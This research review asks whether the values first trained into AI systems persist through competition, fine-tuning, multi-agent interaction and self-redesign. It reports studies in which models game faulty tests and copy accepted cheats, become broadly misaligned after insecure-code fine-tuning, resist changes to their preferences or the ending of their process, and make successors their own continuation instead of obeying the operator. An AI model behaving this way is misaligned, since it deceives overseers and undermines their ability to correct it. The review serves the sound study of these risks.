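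Good agents may also have to protect fragile humans. Feeding them would take few resources, since the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light and a civilisation could use all the rest. Defending them could take far more, because a rival that doesn't care about any particular planet can threaten the Earth, which good agents would be unwilling to lose.

Ten years of reflection before launch uses up a head start of 10 light years over rival ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. Shulman suggests sending ships that wait for later orders. This would solve most of the problem, because the people at home could keep thinking while the ships travelled, though they would still have to trust the ships to obey.

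Hurrying could also lose a lot of value. In a discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant expects failures of reflection to destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Another guesses that 10% would be lost to failures the wisest people alive could avoid and 10% to harder ones, and thinks competition might halve the first loss by discouraging obvious mistakes. Neither gives a calculation, but if the first participant is right, a civilisation could lose as much by reflecting badly as by giving up half the universe.

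An AI that cares what its successors value has to check them, while a less careful rival can skip the checks and grow faster. But the rival's values spread only through the successors that keep them, and without checks, fewer will. Suppose a careful AI makes 190 successors, of which 99.9% share its values, while a careless one makes 200 in the same time. If 90% of the careless AI's successors share its values, it has 180 that do, fewer than the careful AI's 190 or so. If 98% do, it has 196 and comes out ahead. An AI that is happy with any powerful successor can count all 200 and has no need to check their values.

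Finally, some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, so a productive group could still lose its members to a rival belief system. A group that refuses to manipulate people may be at a disadvantage here, especially if AI makes manipulation more effective.

Carlsmith admits that he has made the problem look worse by choosing the rival to suit each example. Good values only have to match the value systems that actually appear, and it would be astonishing if they could match every possible one. A country that has to protect its citizens, for instance, may be competing with another that has to do the same. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, and an agent can likewise be strong against one rival and weak against another. Locusts, for example, give everyone else a reason to unite against them.

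### Competition as a source of care

Beren Millidge took the more hopeful side in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, arguing that fierce competition probably does not destroy everything of value, since it produced human beings. Millidge argues that kindness and love evolved because groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who fight alone. Anger and envy lead people to punish those who cheat or grow too powerful, and curiosity and play help animals learn. Many other mammals have similar drives. Human societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, and Millidge thinks AI societies might invent something similar for the same reasons.

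Competition can also preserve variety. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet many kinds coexist. Millidge attributes this to frequency-dependent selection. When one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks.

The earlier example of a newcomer with an inherent advantage of 1% can show the effect. There, each type gained up to 5% from being common, and the result was two basins. Suppose each type instead loses up to 5% from being common. At a share of p, the newcomer's advantage in percentage points is

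1 − 5p + 5(1 − p) = 6 − 10p

This is positive below 60% and negative above it, so the newcomer settles at 60% from any mixed starting point, and the inferior type keeps the other 40% indefinitely. But the newcomer would take over completely if its inherent advantage were more than 5%.

This is a good argument against a universe of identical replicators, but it doesn't show that the surviving variety would include anything people care about. It also applies better to crowded places than to the edge of an expansion, where a fast ship may meet nobody who could exploit its weaknesses.

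Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about spare resources. *Meditations on Moloch* describes them as protecting values from competition, but Millidge thinks they mostly let values drift at random, usually for the worse. A critic in the discussion agrees that spare resources don't reliably produce goodness, but adds that competition doesn't either. Millidge largely accepts this, claiming only that competition can produce goodness and did so in the human case, and acknowledges that cooperation among AIs might leave humans out.

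The same critic's more serious objection is that caring about a friend is different from finding the friend useful. People quickly drop useful habits when circumstances change, as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they grow up. An AI that cooperates because it benefits from doing so would betray its partners as soon as the benefits stopped. Evolution gave humans a liking for friends that persists when the friends are no longer useful, but an AI clever enough to see the benefits of cooperation may not need to like anyone in order to cooperate.

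### Would AI systems meet the conditions?

Millidge is careful to say that competition leads to human-like values only under certain conditions, and that AI systems may not meet them all.

Agents need roughly equal power, so that they gain more by cooperating than by giving orders. Millidge points out that the strongest agent may still be weaker than all the others combined. If one AI has 30% of all power and seven others have 10% each, the seven can restrain it together, but they couldn't if it had 60%. An intelligence explosion could produce such a gap. Rough equality looks least likely between AIs and unaided humans. One reader observes that humans learned to cooperate with others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Millidge would like to connect human brains directly to AI systems so that people can take part, which assumes they would have something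 to contribute.

They also need to deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two agents each get 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and an agent that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. If the victim never cooperates again, cheating gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below 50% after each round. For AIs that live for millions of years and are close together, the chance should easily be higher than that. This would be much harder to achieve between AIs in distant galaxies, where messages take millions of years.

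Reputation matters for the same reason, and AIs might have excellent memories and be able to read each other's thoughts. That could make cooperation stronger than it has ever been among humans. But if cheating became impossible, honour and anger at cheats would no longer be useful, and Millidge accepts that many human values might then disappear. Reputation could also fail if an AI can escape its bad record by copying itself and starting again under a new name.

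The last condition is limited computation. Millidge treats rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts that people follow because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. AIs with enough computing power could work them out each time, so they might not need such rules. They might still behave impeccably because they calculate that betrayal never benefits them, but their motive would be prudence rather than morality.

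Unlike humans, AIs can also copy themselves and could merge with each other. An AI that gains more chips can fill them with copies of itself, so it may not need partners. If one AI wants paperclips and has 99% of the bargaining power, and another wants staples, they could become a single mind that gives staples 1% of the weight. Merging would preserve weaker values in proportion to their holders' bargaining power, much as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, so values whose holders have none would get no weight. Copying and merging would also remove the old limit on the size of empires, whose rulers had to rely on generals and officials who might betray them. Millidge thinks a series of mergers might end in a singleton, though one with broader values than a single victorious AI, because minds would join only if they got something they wanted.

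Repeated dealings and reputation therefore seem likely to hold among neighbouring AIs. Equal power and limited computation are much less certain, but human survival and care for others as an end in itself depend mainly on those two conditions.

### Continued competition with more than one outcome

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, agents with any values could grow equally well, so the values present at the start would keep their shares. The main reason to doubt that this assumption will ever hold completely is the effort needed to check successors.

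Checking that successors keep the same values could become trivial. AIs might work out once how to pass on their values and then use the method for every later generation, with the resources of whole stars available for the checks. But checking may also get harder as minds get more powerful. A superintelligence could probably verify a human-level mind in minutes, while verifying a new design more capable than itself might take as much effort as verifying the last one did. In that case, agents that take risks with their successors would keep an advantage, and competition would keep changing values for as long as designs kept improving.

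This would weaken two common predictions, because AIs would be less likely to stay devoted to any fixed goal permanently. AIs could not reliably serve human wishes through millions of years of competition, because less careful rivals would gain on them. A paperclip maximiser would have the same problem, since it also has to make sure that its successors keep its goal.

Early choices could still matter in such a world. Agents adapt largely to one another, so many different arrangements can be stable once the agents in them have adjusted to each other. Land vertebrates, for example, still have no more than four limbs, a body plan they inherited from fish that lived over 350 million years ago, despite harsh competition ever since. The starting point had lasting effects, although nobody could have predicted at the time which traits would last.

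If AI civilisation develops in this way, people would do better to create successors whose flourishing is good in itself than to rely on successors obeying them forever. Candidates include accurate emulations of human brains and AIs that share whatever makes human and animal minds matter. Their initial values would change, much as children's do, but would still be their starting point in later competition. It is most reasonable to hope that a trait will last if it puts its holders at little disadvantage or if other agents come to depend on it. A concern for the weak that slowed growth by 1% in every generation would probably not last as long as four limbs have in land vertebrates.

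### What a fully competitive world might keep

Carlsmith expects intelligence and learning to survive in a fully competitive world, because even locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each other. He allows for exceptions, such as a simple replicator that spreads like a blight, but thinks clever rivals would probably beat it eventually.

Consciousness is less certain to survive competition. Competition might remove it, as Bostrom feared, if it uses up resources without helping agents compete. But if any mind that models itself and the world is conscious to some degree, competition can't remove consciousness without also removing abilities that agents need. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but its usefulness gives agents no reason to be kind to those who can offer nothing in return. Carlsmith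 suggests that a world shaped by competition might resemble nature today, which is varied and inventive but also full of conflict. He still thinks it could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to take the risk.

Better estimates could narrow part of the disagreement. Engineers could estimate how much extra speed a ship gains from each additional star's worth of energy, and how many stops it needs. If the gain falls below about one part in a billion, or if ships can fly directly to their destinations, locusts lose most of their advantage in the race. For each generation of AI, developers could also track the cost of checking its values as a share of the cost of building it. A falling share would support the strategy-stealing assumption, while a rising share would suggest competition will keep shaping values.

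Researchers could test Millidge's view in experiments with populations of AI agents. They could let the agents trade, copy themselves and merge while varying how unequal they are, and then change the rules so that cooperating no longer benefits them. If the agents abandoned their partners at once, competition would have produced only agents that cooperate when it benefits them. If some stayed loyal to their own disadvantage, researchers could let the competition continue and see whether those agents survived.

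## Do the values first trained into AI systems last?

Training good values into an early AI system affects the long run only if those values survive further training, contact with users and other AIs, and eventually the design of successors. "Values" here means steady tendencies to choose or act in certain ways, whether or not a model feels anything. Researchers have begun to test whether values survive each of these in language models. Lasting values help early steering only if they were the right ones, because mistaken values could last just as long.

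Developers build language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet. In post-training, developers use much less data to make the model a helpful and harmless assistant. They or their customers can later train it further on a small dataset, which is called fine-tuning.

### Does later training erase early values?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining affects a model more lastingly than later training. They compare the model to a spring. Post-training stretches it, and further fine-tuning lets it return towards its pretrained state.

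In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved snapshots along the way. They then trained later snapshots on text written by earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on text written by later ones. Training later snapshots on earlier text gave a lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so earlier snapshots may simply have written more predictable text.

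In a second, more persuasive experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened when the task was to write positive or negative film reviews. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

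Their theory attributes this to the amount of data. When a small new dataset disturbs a model, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and post-training used 5 billion, the effects of post-training would fade on the order of 100 times as fast. But the proof assumes the model learned all the data together, while real training happens in sequence. The content of the new data also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that examples are most likely to trigger the return when they differ most from what the aligned model would have written.

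If pretraining shapes values more durably than later training does, people who want lasting values should start there. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They pretrained four versions from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Two versions got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AIs behaving badly in one version and well in the other when the stakes were high. In each test question, the model chose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action, such as making its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

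| Text about AI in pretraining | Unacceptable choices, topics covered by the synthetic documents | Unacceptable choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would score 50%, so the ordinary model had almost no disposition on these questions, while the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs had a strong one. The difference remained after both models received the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

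This is the best experimental evidence for steering through early training, but it does not show that the earliest influence prevails. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary model after post-training, so that early influence did not last. Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding the good documents only in the last tenth of base-model training. And they did not try to remove the disposition in post-training, which mostly targeted other problems, such as toxic language and dangerous requests.

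Whether a value lasts also depends on the kind of training that follows. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compared two kinds of post-training on models that had been taught compassion for animals midway through training. Training for general helpfulness eroded the compassion, while training on code preserved it, and this held with two datasets and two training methods. A developer could therefore weaken a value without meaning to. Since customers pay for helpfulness, competition between developers might also erode such values, which would support the selection view. The experiment does not test the effect of competition, and a developer who noticed the loss could add the compassion data again.

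### Can a small push change a model broadly?

Fine-tuning can also produce dispositions that nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes gave harmful advice, praised Nazi ideology or recommended that AIs enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same fine-tuning. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

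In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so not just any new training data causes it. The same insecure code also did not produce it when the user had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. A model that learns to harm an unsuspecting user seems to learn something more general than bad coding.

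The spring theory does not easily explain this, because the secure-code model should also have drifted back towards pretraining. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had no post-training to undo. Training on a narrow dataset can therefore give a model new behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful about early stopping, because in their tests the model kept improving at its task after the misalignment had begun to grow. These findings may be compatible, since stopping early gives up some performance, which a developer may not accept.

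The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers also disagree about what causes the misalignment. Fine-tuning might strengthen a villainous character the model learned in pretraining, the model might be responding to the intent implied by the data, or training might produce broad changes more readily than narrow ones.

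In both *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and the Betley experiments, the effect was stronger in more capable or larger models. That is a bad sign for an intelligence explosion, when developers may have little time to check each new model.

Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in grading to get a good score, may spread through a model in a similar way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites several studies, including Anthropic's November 2025 study of production training, in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones. AI systems that improve other AI systems will rely heavily on automatic grading, so this could easily happen without anyone choosing bad data.

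These results favour the view that accidents can determine an AI's values, but the effects of these accidents are at least partly systematic. Fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice pushes models in a recognisably bad direction, and developers can test for that. The experiments also involve a single round of fine-tuning by people, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that such results do not by themselves show that values drift over a series of updates.

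### Do separate models converge?

If models from different companies ended up with the same values, it would matter less which company got ahead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

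P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 unit more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Utility functions fit the models' preferences better as the models became more capable. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The utilities of different models also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pretrain their models on much of the same text.

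Convergence of this kind is weak evidence that capable minds discover what is right. In the same experiments, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, which hardly anyone would defend. Training on the same text could instead give every model the same flaws, and having several companies build them would then add no safety.

Critics doubt that these choices reveal a single set of values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test than checking for circular preferences. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 75% of the time fails this test, even though its preferences are not circular. Every model tested broke this rule more often than random noise around one fixed ranking could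 explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

Stated preferences may also have little effect on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that preference rankings fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94% of their held-out choices. But they found no reliable effect when they used what the models preferred as an incentive to work harder.

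In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose. The models agreed closely about which kinds of questions to answer, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. For instance, they preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgements. For professional work, the correlation fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and some pairs of models hardly agreed.

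When the models had free time and could write about anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative, and many were about memory or attention. Their choices differed more when they also had a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues also found preferences that training does not obviously explain, such as an aversion to tedious work that is stronger in more capable models.

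Models that give similar answers may therefore still act differently, which matters when an AI runs a company or designs a successor. The evidence is consistent with a mix of influences from shared data and differences between developers. Steering may also have an effect. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios outside the training data. Pretraining large models on text that barely overlaps could separate the effect of shared text from a more general tendency to converge, but it would be expensive.

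### Do models pass their values on?

A model can influence its successors by writing their training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising form of this, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed everything but the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats.

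If any trait could travel this way, a bad disposition might pass through data that looked harmless to every inspector. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give reasons to doubt that traits travel so easily. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. They tested add-ons of different sizes and found that the transfer grew stronger and then weaker as the size increased. When the trait was a preference for wolves, 9% of answers mentioned wolves before training, 50% with a medium-sized add-on, and 10% with the largest. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the effect disappeared.

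The effect also depended on the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. When Nief and colleagues removed it, the 50% fell to 13%. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for values to last through many generations, at least in the small open models they studied. Their result may not extend to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in those models and OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works.

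Values can also pass from one model to another through reward models, which score answers during training and which developers usually build from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Gemma favour communion (warmth and ties to others). It traced both biases to the pretrained models. A developer who picks one of these reward models for convenience may pass its bias on to a new system, much as a lucky first draw influences later ones in Pólya's urn.

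A model might also pass on its values deliberately. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned that they were their weights (stored parameters), one running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version contained no wishes or value judgements.

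Hao and Ho then told each model that it had built a more capable successor for its operator and could decide how to set it up. The unmodified models made the successor follow the operator in 96% of cases and made it their own continuation in 4%. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it their continuation in 48%, 44% and 43% of cases. Those that identified with their weights or a running process, which the successor could not share, did so in about 10%.

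A developer might describe a model's identity without thinking about succession, and so affect by chance what the model does with its successor. A developer who knows about this effect can steer it by choosing the description more carefully. There may be no perfectly safe choice, since the models that identified with a running process objected to ending that process far more often than the unmodified models did.

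The options offered also mattered. In another scenario, where obeying the operator was not an option, even the unmodified models chose to give the successor their own preferences in 98% of cases. All the scenarios were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The answers show an inclination that could preserve early values, whether those values were instilled deliberately or by accident, but not that a model would act on it or know how to make a successor that shared its values.

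### Can other agents overturn a disposition?

A model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a language model working on a programming problem. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway, typically by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test required.

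Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier work. Of the agents that saw an automatic check accept a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models were the same in both groups, and only what they could read differed. Part of the effect came from learning how the check worked. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

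An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied the approach. When a warning from an honest teammate came before the check had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came after.

Cheating spread among AI agents in twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time.

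These experiments favour the selection view most directly. Only cheats passed the check, so cheating spread even though every agent had been told not to cheat. The outcome also depended heavily on the first cheat, which is a kind of path dependence. A developer who tested each agent alone would have missed both effects.

But the change often did not last. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The habit would probably last longer if developers used the agents' accepted work as training data, but Vaid did not test this.

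One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Training can apparently produce a disposition that lasts even when others cheat, although Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Feedback between models and their users

AI systems learn from people who have learned from AI systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one AI and a group of people who are trying to estimate the same number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also uses the AI's estimate, which is based on what all the people believe. The people treat the AI as an independent source and so count their own evidence twice.

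Suppose the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Old evidence that goes from the people to the AI and back returns multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, the echo grows, and errors in the first few measurements eventually outweigh all later measurements. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to push it above 1. The group then becomes very confident in a wrong answer, and early luck determines which one.

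The result depends on people never realising that the AI is repeating their own views. Real people can check facts independently, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to an opinion when it comes from a larger group. AI systems also increasingly learn from sources other than human opinion, such as mathematical proofs and experiments, but such checks are harder to find for moral questions.

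Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 language-model agents that discussed four controversial topics and consulted an AI authority, which drew its views from theirs. On every topic, the agents moved to nearly the same position, close to one end of the scale. The language model simulating people in this experiment may be easier to persuade than real people.

Data from real users is less clear. In about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of three switches to an updated model, which fits the feedback theory. But when Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant fall. Other changes at the same dates could also explain the results, so they are weak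 evidence for lasting effects on values. Although the mathematical model supports the view that chance decides the outcome, the user data doesn't yet strongly support any view.

### What changes when systems redesign themselves

No experiment has followed an AI system's values through a long series of its own redesigns. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes mathematical results about idealised agents that preserve their goals, and experiments in which alignment shifted over a few updates. It treats persistence over longer sequences as an open question. One difficulty is that a system able to change how it improves itself can also change the tests its successors must pass.

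Evaluators can drift too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* says that if developers retrain an evaluator on work it has already approved, each round may reinforce its blind spots. Combined with Vaid's result about accepted cheats, this suggests how a small flaw in grading might become a lasting feature of a line of systems.

More capable systems might resist changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and larger models rated reversals of strong preferences more negatively than smaller models did. If this aversion affects how models act, early values, whether chosen or accidental, could become more durable as AI advances.

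The experiments mostly measure one step, and a simple calculation shows why the long run also depends on what happens after a loss. Suppose each redesign has a chance a of turning good values bad and a chance b of turning bad values good. After n redesigns, starting with good values instead of bad ones changes the chance of having good values by

(1 − a − b)ⁿ

Suppose each redesign has a 2% chance of turning good values bad and an 8% chance of turning bad values good. Starting with good values rather than bad ones then raises the chance of having good values by 35 percentage points after ten redesigns, but by only half a point after fifty. By that time the chance is about 80%, whichever values the first system had. If both chances are 0.01% instead, the difference is still 99 points after fifty redesigns, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the first system's values.

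Present experiments don't show how likely good values are to turn bad, or bad values to turn good, in systems that redesign themselves, and these chances could change as the systems become more capable. Researchers could estimate them with small models by starting some lines with good values and others with bad ones, letting each generation help train the next, and checking whether the lines' values stay different. If the values become similar, developers would do better to improve the process that produces each successor than to perfect the first model.

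## What history and evolution show about early choices

Nobody can rerun the history of civilisation to see whether a different start would have led somewhere else, but researchers have rerun smaller processes many times from the same starting point. Technologies, laws and beliefs have much longer records, but with only one run to study, it is hard to tell whether the ones that prevailed did so through luck or merit.

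### One list of songs, many worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known study of this kind. The researchers invited 14,341 people to a website where they could play 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The others were split into separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each of the two experiments had eight worlds of about 700 people each, and every song started with zero downloads.

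A song's success varied more between these worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

The second experiment strengthened the influence by listing songs in order of popularity instead of at random. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that this raised a visitor's chance of playing the current favourite from about 20% to almost 50%. Inequality between songs, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28–0.42 to 0.45–0.56. The differences between worlds grew by about half, although this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

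A third experiment, whose 2,930 visitors were older and more international, produced similar inequality but different hits. The ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. So the outcome depended on who was choosing as well as on luck.

Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that the experiments may have ended too early to show lasting effects. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' popularity with their quality. The table gives the average rank correlation across the eight worlds, and the last column gives the correlation expected if people had ignored popularity.

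| Order of songs | Earlier half | Later half | Quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| By popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The effect of quality had almost fully returned by the later half when influence was weak, but it was still recovering when influence was strong, and in one strong-influence world the correlation fell.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts also inverted the popularity ranking partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then benefited or suffered from their false position, but the very best ones recovered. In his reanalysis, van de Rijt looked at 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse one, and in every pair the better song was regaining ground when the experiment ended. He also ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, and the option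 that most people preferred when choosing independently won every time.

A simple model shows when such a correction works. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but that by luck 95 of the first 100 choose A. If later visitors give equal weight to their own taste and to A's current share, the next one chooses A with a probability of 55%, so A's share falls. In general, if they give popularity a weight of w, the gap between A's share and 15% shrinks in proportion to

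n^−(1 − w)

where n is the number of choices so far. With w at 0.5, the gap falls from 80 points to 8 after 10,000 choices. With w at 0.9, it is still about 50 points at that stage, and reducing it to 8 would take a trillion choices, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. In Pólya's urn, w is exactly 1, and the gap never closes on average.

An early accident whose effect would fade given enough time can therefore still decide the outcome if something ends the process first. An intelligence explosion could do that by giving power to whoever happens to be ahead. The correction in these experiments also only returned people to the songs they already preferred, without their taste having to improve, so it is weak evidence that crowds find moral truths.

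A single dissenter can also make people less likely to copy an error. Van de Rijt cites Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the error 37% of the time when everyone before them had made it, but only 9% of the time when one person had answered correctly. He expects self-correction only where people can see unpopular options, nobody punishes those who choose them, and an option doesn't become more useful as more people adopt it. But many technologies do become more useful as more people adopt them, and many governments have hidden unpopular options and punished people for choosing them.

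### Replaying evolution

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and gave them all the same diet, with limited glucose. His laboratory froze a sample of each every 500 generations, so researchers can revive an earlier population and let it evolve again.

The twelve populations evolved similarly in most respects. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that all of them became fitter, grew faster and evolved larger cells, and that helpful mutations often occurred in the same genes. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start and that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. That population then grew several-fold. The other eleven hadn't acquired the ability by generation 65,000.

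The ability to use citrate may have required one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have needed earlier mutations that had accumulated for other reasons. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this by restarting the population from 16 points in its past and replaying its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and even then rarely. The population's earlier history had made the change possible without making it inevitable.

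*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why the bacteria took so long to evolve the ability to use citrate. The ability would have been slightly useful to the original bacteria, but any cell that acquired it early would have lost out to rivals that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made the new ability harmful. It could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations, and once the big gains on glucose had ended. By analogy, a trait that helps AI systems slightly could disappear during a period of rapid progress but succeed if it appeared later.

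Researchers dispute how much chance explains why only one population in the long-term *E. coli* evolution experiment (LTEE) evolved the ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) accept that no other population has done so, but question what many conclude from this about chance. They had helped to produce new citrate users in a separate study that selected directly for the ability. Blount and colleagues note that this required prolonged and intense selection. Both results can be correct, because an outcome that is rare under one kind of selection may be common under another. If so, changing what competition rewards may be a better way to steer an intelligence explosion than waiting for a lucky variant.

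An early lead in fitness also failed to predict the eventual winner in another of the twelve populations. Researchers revived four closely related clones from an early stage and replayed their competition. The line that had eventually won was less fit than its rival at that point, but it was better able to produce large improvements.

### Gould against Conway Morris

These experiments bear on an older dispute. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life. He thought that small early differences would lead to an entirely different living world, and doubted "that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, believes that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited", because only a few designs solve a given problem well.

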